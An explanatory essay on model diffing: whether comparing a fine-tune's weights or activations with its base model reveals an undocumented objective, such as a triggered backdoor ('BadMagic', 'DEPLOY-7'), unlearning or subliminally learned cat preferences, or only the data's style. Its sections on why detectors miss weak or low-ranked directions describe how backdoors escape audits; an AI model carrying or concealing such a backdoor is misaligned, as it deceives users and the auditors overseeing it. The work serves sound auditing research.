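# Whether a weight difference can reveal an undocumented training objective or only the style of the training data

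## What a weight difference contains and what counts as an objective

A language model is a program that scores every possible next piece of text using billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights in two rounds. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a general model. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round on selected examples, then adapts that model to some use, such as answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the result is called the fine-tune. Companies and hobbyists publish many models of both kinds, but they publish the training examples much less often.

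Anyone who has the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version can subtract one from the other. The resulting weight difference contains every change the fine-tuning made, and researchers have begun to search it for traces of undocumented training. Model diffing means studying a fine-tuned model by comparing it with its base model, through the weights or otherwise. It is unclear how much such a comparison can reveal. A difference that points to whales may come from training the model to steer conversations towards whales, or from ordinary training on texts that happened to mention them.

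### Two sets of weights and no records

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. The full training data behind released weights frequently stays private, so an auditor, someone who has to judge such a model, often has the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after fine-tuning but no account of the training between them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which the auditor is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

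Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares model diffing with the tools programmers use to review an update, which pick out the 50 lines that changed so the programmer can skip the other million. The comparison is slightly too favorable to model diffing, because a fine-tune can make small changes to nearly all of a model's weights, and a person can't read those numbers the way they can read code.

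### The residual stream and the weight difference

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

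Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds to the residual stream only through its last matrix, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices "writers". They use "readers" for the matrices that take the residual stream as input.

For each weight matrix, the difference ΔW is the fine-tune's matrix minus the base model's. Given an input vector *a*, the fine-tune's matrix outputs what the base model's would, plus ΔW·*a*. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried detection using only the fine-tune's weights, and it was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

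A matrix with millions of entries is unreadable as it stands. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a ranked sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one singular direction and has three parts. The vector *v* is an input pattern, *u* is the vector that the matrix adds when the pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the connection. The *u* vectors are at right angles to one another, as are the *v* vectors. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest, and the squares of all the singular values add up to the squared size of the matrix, so each direction accounts for a definite share of it. Flipping the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves the term unchanged, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode every direction twice, once with each sign.

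Many fine-tunes are built to change a weight matrix along only a few directions. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fine-tuning method that freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that ΔW = BA. In GPT-3, where the model's internal vectors have 12,288 entries, a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 update needs about 98,000 and changes the matrix along at most four singular directions. The publisher may merge the update into the original weights, but subtracting the original weights recovers it, apart from rounding error. The update is also small compared with the matrix it modifies, which partly explains why the subtraction is worth doing. For one attention matrix of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a size of 61.95 for the original and 6.91 for the rank-4 update.

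### Weights, activations, outputs, and the step into words

An auditor can compare the two models at three places, one of which is the weights. Comparing weights requires no text, so even a behaviour the model almost never shows is at least present in what the auditor examines. But an auditor can miss the change by analysing the wrong matrices. For example, a method that decomposes only the matrices that write to the residual stream misses a fine-tune that changed only the matrices that read from it.

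To compare activations, the auditor runs the same text through both models and subtracts one residual stream from the other. The Activation Difference Lens, one of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues test, averages this difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 generic texts. The result depends on whether those texts bring out the change. Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate this by applying principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to a model that obeys harmful requests when a trigger is present. The method separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but failed when it contained only 10.

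Comparing outputs requires the least access, since the auditor needs only the scores that the two models give each possible next token. Diff Mining, another method Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, compares these scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 generic texts. It records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. It too can find only what has some effect on how the model handles ordinary text.

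To interpret the vectors obtained from weights and activations, an auditor needs to translate them into words. The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding, as if the remaining layers would not change it. The result is a token readout, a ranked list of vocabulary words. This method often works but sometimes fails badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently.

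*Verbalizable Representations* introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this with one extra matrix per layer. The matrix records how a small change to the residual stream at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts. The auditor multiplies the vector by this matrix before decoding it. The lens only covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also doesn't solve the harder problem of explaining why training put a direction there. If "whale" tops the list, the auditor learns only that the direction promotes that word.

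### Three senses of "objective"

People who ask what a model's training objective was may mean three different things, and the answers need very different evidence.

The narrowest meaning of "objective" is the loss formula, which defines the quantity that the training software minimises. Fine-tuning usually raises the probability of each token in the training answers, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues use this formula for both summarising articles and translating questions into database commands. The formula is the same whether the answers teach good manners or sabotage, so an auditor who recovered it would learn almost nothing about what the model was trained to do.

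"Objective" can also mean the behaviour that training selected for, which is what the fine-tune now does because the examples, or the rewards in reinforcement learning, favoured it. This is the useful meaning for an auditor, and "training objective" is best kept for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues show that this behaviour can differ between models even when the loss formula is the same. For each of their backdoored models, they train a matched control on the same prompts with the same recipe, changing only the answers to the triggered prompts. In the standard pairs the loss formula is also identical, yet only one of the two models has a backdoor.

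Training also selects for data style, meaning the subject, format and tone that the examples share. If every answer is cheerful, the loss falls as the model becomes cheerful, just as it falls when the model learns the behaviour the trainer cared about. If someone fine-tunes a model to make it cheerful, the tone is that behaviour. So nothing in the training calculation separates an objective from a style. A researcher draws the distinction by holding the style fixed, varying the behaviour, and observing how the weight difference changes.

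The last sense is the trainer's intention, which no method can read from weights alone. Training calculates the final weights from the starting weights, the examples and their order, the recipe (such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data), and the random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random choices. The trainer's purpose is not an input. Suppose two people train the same base model on the same data, with the same recipe and seed, on hardware that does the arithmetic in the same order. One wants to test detection tools and the other wants to distribute a sabotaged model. They get identical weights, so nobody can tell the two purposes apart from the weights alone.

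Petrowitsch and colleagues have published five backdoored models together with the training data and code. One of the models refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the word "BadMagic". They built the models to compare backdoor detectors, but someone else could use the same code to backdoor a model maliciously.

An auditor who finds such a model can often make a sound inference about its purpose, because refusals that vanish at one rare word are unlikely to be an accident. But that inference depends on knowledge of people and of how accidents usually look, since the auditor can learn only the behaviour and the word from the weights. Purpose is harder to infer when there is no secret word. Anthropic compared the internal features of different models and found one in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing this feature made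 the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is strong evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour. But Anthropic says the method cannot determine whether the feature came from deliberate training or was an unintended effect of the data. Comparing weights instead of features has the same limit.

### Why behaviour and style end up in the same sum

The two mix because of how training changes a matrix. For each token in a training example, the matrix takes in a vector *x* and outputs another. After the model makes its prediction, the software works backwards to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of that output. These numbers form the error signal, *g*. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient for one token is the outer product *g xᵀ*, a table in which the entry at row *i* and column *j* is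 the *i*-th number of *g* times the *j*-th number of *x*, and that the gradient for a whole text is the sum of these tables over its tokens.

Training moves the matrix a small step against this gradient for each batch of examples, which is why Hu and colleagues call ΔW the "accumulated gradient update". ΔW is therefore a very long sum of outer products, which singular value decomposition rewrites as a short one. Terms that point the same way merge into a single large term, while terms that point in scattered directions partly cancel or end up in components with small singular values.

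The error signal also explains why a direction in the weights can decode into words. Katz and colleagues show that, at the top of the model, this signal is a weighted sum of the vectors that stand for tokens. The training answer's token has weight *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it, and every other token is weighted by its own probability. The training answer's token therefore has the largest weight in absolute value. Because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, this sum also reaches the MLPs of earlier layers. Training thus pushes the MLP writers towards the words of the training answers, whatever role those words play there.

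In the same formula, the weight is only −0.01 if the model already gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, but −0.90 if the probability was 0.10. A shared trait therefore changes the model's parameters substantially only to the extent that the base model lacked it. Petrowitsch and colleagues use this when they build their test models. They take the normal answers from a model in the same family as the base model and close to it in style, so that fine-tuning changes as little as possible apart from the backdoor.

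The sum does not separate style from behaviour. If every answer opens with the same phrase or uses numbered lists, that habit contributes a term in every example, always in much the same direction, while a behaviour contributes only in the examples that contain it. Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the top singular directions of ΔW correspond to newly acquired behaviours. The outer-product argument supports a weaker claim, that the top directions correspond to whatever contributed most, and a writing style shared by all the examples is a strong candidate. Their list of findings in released models includes emoji use, which could count as either style or behaviour.

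The argument is exact only for the simplest kind of training. Katz and colleagues analyse a single backward pass. Over a long training run, the inputs and error signals shift as the weights change. Adam, the optimiser in the LoRA experiments, also rescales each entry of the matrix separately, which distorts the outer products. Shared traits probably still tend to accumulate, but the clean sums in the next example are not measurements.

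### A constructed example

The numbers here are invented to make the arithmetic visible. A fine-tune uses 1,000 examples, all in the same cheerful tone. In 200 of them the answer also carries a hidden behaviour, say a recommendation of one particular brand. Each example adds one unit of change for the tone, always in the same direction. Each of the 200 adds one further unit for the behaviour, in a direction at right angles to the tone's direction on both the input side and the output side. Then

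ΔW = 1,000 · u(tone) v(tone)ᵀ + 200 · u(behaviour) v(behaviour)ᵀ

and this is already the singular value decomposition. The singular values are 1,000 and 200. Their squares are 1,000,000 and 40,000, so the tone holds 96.2% of the squared size of the difference and the behaviour 3.8%. A ratio of five to one in the data has become a ratio of twenty-five to one. If only 10 examples carry the behaviour, its singular value is 10 and its share is about 0.01%.

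The behaviour still ranks second despite its small share, so a method that decodes the top four directions of each writer, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, would find it. It ranks lower when the examples have more other features in common. Suppose the examples also shared a subject, a typical length, a layout and a stock opening, each contributing 1,000 units in its own direction. The behaviour would then rank sixth, and decoding only the top four would miss it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions of each matrix in their main experiments. In the poisoned model mentioned earlier, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the others ranked twelfth in its matrix.

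A matched control is a model trained with the same 1,000 prompts, recipe and tone, but with the brand left out of the 200 answers. Ideally, its weight difference contains only the tone term. Subtracting it from the first weight difference then removes the tone and leaves only the behaviour, whether 200 examples showed it or 10. Researchers who train both models themselves can build such a control, but an auditor with no training records normally cannot, because it requires the prompts.

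In real runs, the directions overlap. Suppose the tone and the behaviour respond to the same input pattern, which is likely when no trigger sets the 200 examples apart. The two terms then collapse into one, with a singular value of about 1,020 and an output that is five parts tone to one part behaviour. The decomposition yields no second direction, and a token readout would show mostly cheerful words. Another problem arises if the directions are at right angles, as before, but all 1,000 examples carry the behaviour. Both singular values then equal 1,000, and any rotated mixture of the two directions is an equally valid decomposition. This is the usual situation when a model is fine-tuned for one behaviour that every example shows.

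A weight difference also contains noise. Hu and colleagues trained updates of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same base model and compared their directions. The leading directions overlapped. The others did not, and Hu and colleagues suggest that these may be mostly random noise accumulated during training. A behaviour with a singular value of 10 could easily go unnoticed among such directions.

The random seed also affects the weight difference. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds shared some leading directions, more in one kind of attention matrix than in another, while two random matrices shared none. This suggests that part of the data's effect on the weights doesn't depend on the seed. But subtracting a control trained with another seed cancels only that shared part and leaves the noise from both runs. If the noise in the two runs is independent and equal in size, the result has about 1.4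 times as much noise as either run alone. A trainer who wants to hide something can deliberately make these problems worse.

### A scale of claims

It is easy to mistake evidence for a modest claim about a fine-tune for evidence of a bold one, so it helps to rank the claims by strength. One of the test models from Petrowitsch and colleagues can illustrate them. When its prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7», it answers the question as usual but also includes a fact or comparison about whales.

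1. Something changed. A weight difference that is not zero establishes this, and a large one in particular layers shows where. Almost every fine-tune passes.
2. The subject of the data, or their format or tone. The word "whale" near the top of a token readout suggests that whales came up in training. A model fine-tuned on marine biology textbooks could give the same readout.
3. The behaviour. The model brings up whales when the question is about something else. To support this, an auditor needs the fine-tune's own answers, or a comparison with a model whose training shared the subject and lacked the behaviour.
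4. The condition that switches it on. Finding the trigger string in the weights falls short of this. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly the changed readers respond to each token, and controls trained on the same prompts without any backdoor ranked the triggers as high as the backdoored models did. The test is to put the string into prompts, take it out again, and see whether the answers change.
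5. The purpose. Why somebody wanted a model that talks about whales on command is a question about that person, and the evidence has to come from documents, testimony or other knowledge of the trainer.

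## Released chat models whose training was not documented

Released chat models are hard to audit because one round of fine-tuning teaches them many things at once. Zhong and Raghunathan built WeightWatch, a tool that searches the weight differences of such models. They tried it on models whose hidden training they already knew about, then on three popular chat models. Only one of the three has public training data, so most of their findings on the other two have no independent check.

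### How WeightWatch works

In each layer, WeightWatch takes the weight differences of the attention and MLP output matrices and keeps the output vectors *u* of the 20 strongest singular directions of each. Zhong and Raghunathan skip the last three layers for numerical stability, so a 32-layer model gives 1,160 vectors instead of 1,280.

To find out what the vectors respond to, WeightWatch runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tune and measures the cosine similarity between the residual stream at each token and each vector, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). It records the highest and lowest value for each vector. If a new input produces a value more than 0.01 outside a vector's range, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range to include that value.

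False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high for a given range and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* ranges, the probability that it causes at least one false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 ranges and 50,000 conversations, this limit is 4%. The real rate should be lower, since an odd input is likely to fall outside many ranges at once.

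The tool's ranges depend on the traffic, so if the traffic already contains the unusual behaviour, the ranges widen to include it and the tool stops responding to it.

### Tests on backdoored models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three families of Llama 2 7B models, all of which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They set the ranges on about 50,000 ordinary conversations. For every model, the tool wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of held-out conversations.

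WeightWatch flagged every triggered completion in four of the five LoRA fine-tuned models and 66.67% in the fifth, which is triggered by "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the misses to "2024" and "OpenAI", which people type often, but this probably explains only some of them. When they replicated the model with three strings that nobody types by accident, the share of prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27.27% to 52.53%, but the share of completions flagged reached only 69.70%. The comparison is imperfect because the replication may have used a different batch size and the resulting model was somewhat incoherent.

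The second family contained nine models with all their weights trained, each saved at five points during training. Detection averaged 100% for single triggers, 100% for pairs that must appear together, and 93% for models that react to either of two triggers. All the misses came at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoor matured at around step 250. An earlier batch, trained on poorer data, gave incoherent answers, and detection averaged only 56% and 73% for the two-trigger designs, so careless data can apparently obscure a backdoor unintentionally.

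The most informative test of whether a behaviour can be separated from other changes used five models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. Each weight difference was computed by subtracting the weights of raw Llama 2 7B, so it contained the effects of the model's safety training as well as its backdoor. WeightWatch flagged between 99.04% and 100% of triggered completions. A cruder method, which measures only how far the activations have moved from the base model's, caught as few as 11.50% of triggered prompts in one model. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger, because safety training moves the activations too. WeightWatch could tell the two changes apart because it splits the weight difference into directions.

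This is a favourable case, though, because a trigger gives the behaviour its own input pattern, which a chat model's ordinary habits lack. Zhong and Raghunathan also supplied the triggered prompts themselves, whereas a real auditor would have to wait for someone to use the trigger, then read the flagged conversation and work out what was odd about it.

### Tests on models trained to forget

Zhong and Raghunathan examined three models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove a subject from a model. One was trained to forget Harry Potter, one to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and one to break down when it receives harmful requests. They set the ranges using the ordinary conversations with the relevant subjects removed, then asked the models about those subjects. WeightWatch flagged 91.00% of completions for the Harry Potter model, 36.21% for the biology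 and cybersecurity model, and 95.42% for the model trained to break down, with at most 1.79% false alarms.

They also tested the more realistic case, in which the auditor does not know the subject. They left the conversations unfiltered and read the ones that set the records. "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of the record-setting conversations for the Harry Potter model and in no more than four for any other model, so the auditor would have found the right subject.

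But the auditor could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the cluster of Harry Potter conversations, because training a model to be an expert on Harry Potter would probably produce the same cluster. The model's answers make clear that this training had the opposite purpose. When the researchers asked it about the giant spider Aragog, it placed the creature in a story called "Harry Huggins".

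WeightWatch can also remove a flagged direction from the residual stream as the model runs. Unlearning had lowered the biology model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2, and this intervention raised it to 56.2. To get this result, the researchers had to set the tool so that it reacted to 8.54% of ordinary inputs. The same intervention failed on the Harry Potter model, which then named the right series but credited it to R. L. Stine. The biology result shows that some of these directions control what a model does, which is much better evidence than a list of matching conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan did not collect evidence this strong for most of their findings in released chat models.

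### Three released models

For the audit, the researchers compared the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base versions. They ran a million conversations, mostly logs of people using ChatGPT, through each chat model. For each direction, they took the 30 conversations with the highest similarity and the 30 with the lowest, and sampled ten from each group. GPT-5.1 summarised each set of ten in at most ten words. The researchers read some of the summaries, had Gemini 3 Pro pick out interesting ones, and counted keywords.

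This produced roughly 1,000 to 1,200 summaries per model, and how often some topics appear differs between models. Words for mathematics appear in 62 of Llama's summaries, 19 of Qwen's and 11 of OLMo's. Translation appears in 85 of Qwen's, 37 of OLMo's and 24 of Llama's. Refusals appear in 69 of Llama's, 64 of Qwen's and 16 of OLMo's. A few summaries for each model mention emoji or requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Politics appears in six of Qwen's summaries and in none of the others'.

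Most of the summaries are much less interesting than this. Around 40% match a search for words such as "end" or "conclusion", and many describe only punctuation or word fragments. For example, one direction in Qwen has the summary "Truncated multilingual translation replies, emphasizing final punctuation or words".

The claim about Chinese ideology in Qwen is weaker than it sounds. One of the political summaries describes conversations about programming, algorithms and "one historical political incident", and another refers to "short everyday or political words". Zhong and Raghunathan also searched the record-setting conversations directly and found the Chinese word for socialism in 15 of them for Qwen, but also in 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama.

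One direction in Llama shows how a reader can either overstate a topic or miss it. Two of its ten sample conversations, including the top one, are about Chinese political doctrine. The other eight cover subjects such as programming, Japanese grammar and the First World War. Someone who read only the top conversation would call the direction political, while the ten-word summary doesn't mention politics.

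The frequency of "marketing" in the record-setting conversations seems to reflect the test conversations more than the models. The word appears in 81 of these conversations for OLMo and 84 for Llama, which Zhong and Raghunathan take as a sign of marketing data in the fine-tuning. But the same search found it in 85, 91 and 73 conversations for the three unlearned models. The fine-tuning under study did not teach those models marketing, so their counts must have another cause. Zhong and Raghunathan used fewer conversations for the unlearned models and warn against a close numerical comparison.

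The Midjourney result passes the same check. The counts are 83 conversations for OLMo and 47 for Qwen, compared with at most eight for an unlearned model. Llama's tendency towards equations passes less clearly.

### What OLMo's public data confirm

Zhong and Raghunathan could check their findings for OLMo because its fine-tuning data are public. They drew 3,000 examples from its supervised data (prompts with model answers) and had a language model judge which topics each one touched on. They did the same for its preference data, which rank one answer above another. For each topic, the table lists the share of supervised examples that touched on it and the number of OLMo summaries that match it.

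| Topic | Share of supervised examples | Matching summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem solving | 7.74% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 0 |
| Refusal by the assistant | 1.13% | 16 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0 |

Every topic with matching summaries occurs in the data, but the number of summaries does not reliably indicate how common the topic is. Politics makes up 3.74% of the supervised examples and has no matching summary, while Midjourney makes up only 0.13%, or about four examples out of 3,000, and has three. This may be because the base model could already write about politics but had seen few chatbots composing prompts for an image generator, though the counts are too small to test that explanation.

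Zhong and Raghunathan traced the Midjourney finding to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared. They describe findings of this sort as "fine-tuning priorities", but a subject that appears in roughly one example in a thousand was probably not a priority. More likely, some of the people who shared their conversations happened to be making pictures. The finding was true of OLMo's data, but an auditor without the data could easily have mistaken it for something the developers wanted. Zhong and Raghunathan infer that Qwen's training used similar data, which is plausible, but nobody outside Qwen's developer can check it.

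Most of the findings belong on the second step of the scale of claims, which covers the subject, format and tone of the data. Mathematics, Midjourney, marketing and Chinese ideology are subjects, although the last two are doubtful even as subjects. Emoji use is a matter of tone, and Qwen's mix of languages is also a matter of style. Only 43.4% of Qwen's record-setting conversations are in English, compared with 59.1% for OLMo and 62.5% for Llama, which fits Qwen's own account of its multilingual training.

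The researchers also tested the models' emoji behaviour with 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. In the example they print, a birthday message, OLMo and Qwen used emoji and Llama used capital letters instead. This shows that the models behave differently, but the difference is itself one of tone.

Refusal comes closest to an objective, because it is a behavior that doesn't depend on the subject of the conversation. The evidence is still indirect. ChatGPT wrote much of the text in the conversations, so a direction that responds to refusals may show only that the audited model detects refusals in text it reads. A better test would be to remove the direction and see whether the model stops refusing. Zhong and Raghunathan did a similar test on the model trained to break down on harmful requests. It complied with 82.08% of those requests when they removed directions and also started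 its answers with an agreeable phrase.

### Comparing activations with a crosscoder

Other researchers have compared chat models with their base versions through activations. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of "latents", each one ideally standing for a single concept. A latent *j* has one strength *f*ⱼ, shared by both models, and two vectors, one per model. Adding up the active latents should approximately reproduce the activations *h* of each model:

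*h*(base) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base)  and  *h*(chat) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat),

apart from a constant. If the base model's vector for some latent has zero length, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers took such latents to be what chat training had added.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and got 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, most of which turned out to be artefacts. They trace these artefacts to the penalty that keeps the number of active latents small, which is each latent's strength *f*ⱼ times the combined length of its base and chat vectors. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink the base vector to zero, making the latent look chat-only.

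The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent or two. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a vector of length 3 in each model. One shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (3 + 3) = 6, and two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. The crosscoder may therefore report one shared concept as two, one that seems new in the chat model and one that seems to have been lost from the base model.

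To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only latent they could find in the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents. This rule doesn't push vectors to shrink, and it discourages duplicate latents because they take up some of that fixed number. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test, and many were interpretable. Some respond to harmful requests, one to false statements by the user, and another to personal questions about the model, such as when it was last scared.

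About 40% of these latents fire mainly on template tokens, the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues found that much of the chat behaviour depends on these tokens. They ran the later layers of the chat model on its own activations at the markers and the base model's activations everywhere else. The predictions came about as close to the chat model's normal ones as when they added the more chat-specific half of the latents. An auditor who dismisses a direction as "only formatting" because it responds to such markers may be discarding one that the chat behaviour depends on.

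Even the improved crosscoder captures only part of the difference between the base and chat models. Adding all its latents to the base model's activations closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole replies. Adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce closed slightly more. The method also can't tell a new concept from an old one that now fires in new situations, and fine-tuning may well produce mostly the second kind of change.

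A later crosscoder gives better evidence about ideology than the weight differences do. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a crosscoder with part of its dictionary reserved for each model. They found several latents for pro-China narratives in Qwen, including the one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party that Anthropic describes, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening the American latent made Llama assert American superiority, though weakening it had no clear effect. This evidence reaches the third step of the scale because changing the latents changed the models' behaviour.

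The comparison does not confirm the WeightWatch finding, because Qwen3-8B is a later model than Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison is also between two finished chat models from different companies, so a difference may come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

### Ability or polish in a documented fine-tune

SimPO is a published method that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one in each pair. It raised the ratings of Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues asked whether SimPO had improved the model's abilities or only polished its answers. Because the method is documented, the case also shows how much of a known objective one can recover by comparing the model before and after SimPO.

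The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder directly on the chat model and its SimPO version, and found no latents unique to either. They suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model writes without adding new internal concepts.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model separately with the original pretrained Gemma and found 113 latents unique to the ordinary chat model and 92 unique to the SimPO version. They used a language model to sort these latents into categories, then compared each category's share between the two models. In the SimPO version, the share was 32.8% higher for safety and content moderation, 43.8% higher for linguistic capabilities and 151.7% higher for instruction following. It was 17.4% lower for specialised capabilities, which include code, 44.1% lower for the model's references to itself and 68.5% lower for hallucination detection. The researchers conclude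 that SimPO produced specific shifts in capability and may have reduced some self-checking in favour of confident answers.

These percentages are relative changes in very small shares. Instruction following, for example, went from 1.79% to 4.49% of the latents. The published shares match whole-number counts out of 112 and 89 latents, slightly below the totals above. By those counts, instruction following went from two latents to four, and hallucination detection from four to one. The 32.8% rise in safety is a change from 18 of 112 latents to 19 of 89. Two crosscoders trained separately could easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to SimPO.

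The LMArena ratings don't fit the latent categories well either. On this site, where people vote between the answers of two models, the SimPO version gained 19 points overall after a correction for style. Code and mathematics each gained 11 points, although Boughorbel and colleagues say these scores reflect the decline in code and mathematics latents. Instruction following had the largest rise in latents but gained 14 points, less than the overall figure. The overall gain after the style correction is better evidence against a purely cosmetic improvement than anything in the latents, although such a correction can remove only the aspects of style that were measured.

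## A model trained on number lists that came to prefer cats

A fine-tune's token readout can contain the word "cat" even if its training data never mentioned cats. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preference for cats by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote, an effect they called subliminal learning. The subject and format of the data have no visible connection with the trait, so a comparison with the base model can reveal the trait without revealing the subject and format, or the reverse.

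### How the preference gets through

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely follow the original design, using two copies of the same model. They tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. Then they ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with random three-digit numbers, and throw out any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They fine-tune the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.

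The student answered 50 questions, 100 times each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of answers containing "cat" rose from 9.5% before training to 39.0% after it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that connects the effect to model diffing. They ran the models on number prompts and averaged two differences between residual streams *h*:

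*v*(teacher) = average of *h*(base model told to love cats) − *h*(base model with a neutral prompt)

*v*(student) = average of *h*(student with a neutral prompt) − *h*(base model with a neutral prompt)

The second vector is an ordinary activation difference. Its cosine similarity with the first rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. That student is a matched control, so the number format alone can't explain the alignment. When Blank and colleagues replaced the student's activations along *v*(student) with the base model's, the trait's effect on the student's answers fell by more than half.

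By their account, an internal shift towards cats also slightly changes which numbers a model chooses, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes references to cats but doesn't remove these changes. The student predicts the numbers slightly better if it makes the same internal shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. Each example moves the weights only weakly in that direction, but the effects accumulate because the examples share the same bias, as they would for any other shared trait.

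The numbers therefore do carry a signal, though no reader would recognise it. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, locate it in "divergence tokens", the roughly 5–18% of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher's replies began with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, the random lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In four larger OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, so most of the signal in those models seems to lie in how the numbers follow one another.

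Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Tang and colleagues have since shown that number lists can transmit a preference without a shared base model, but usually only weakly. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students passed that test, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

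### Reading the preference from the difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied the Activation Difference Lens to a Qwen 2.5 7B student that Cloud and colleagues had trained, using unrelated web text as input. To decode the averaged activation difference, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. "Cat" came fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. The other top-ten tokens the paper prints are an arrow and line breaks. The arrow received 95.3% of the probability, likely because the prompt consists of words joined by arrows.

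They also added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the student's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the student offered "a cozy cat coffee".

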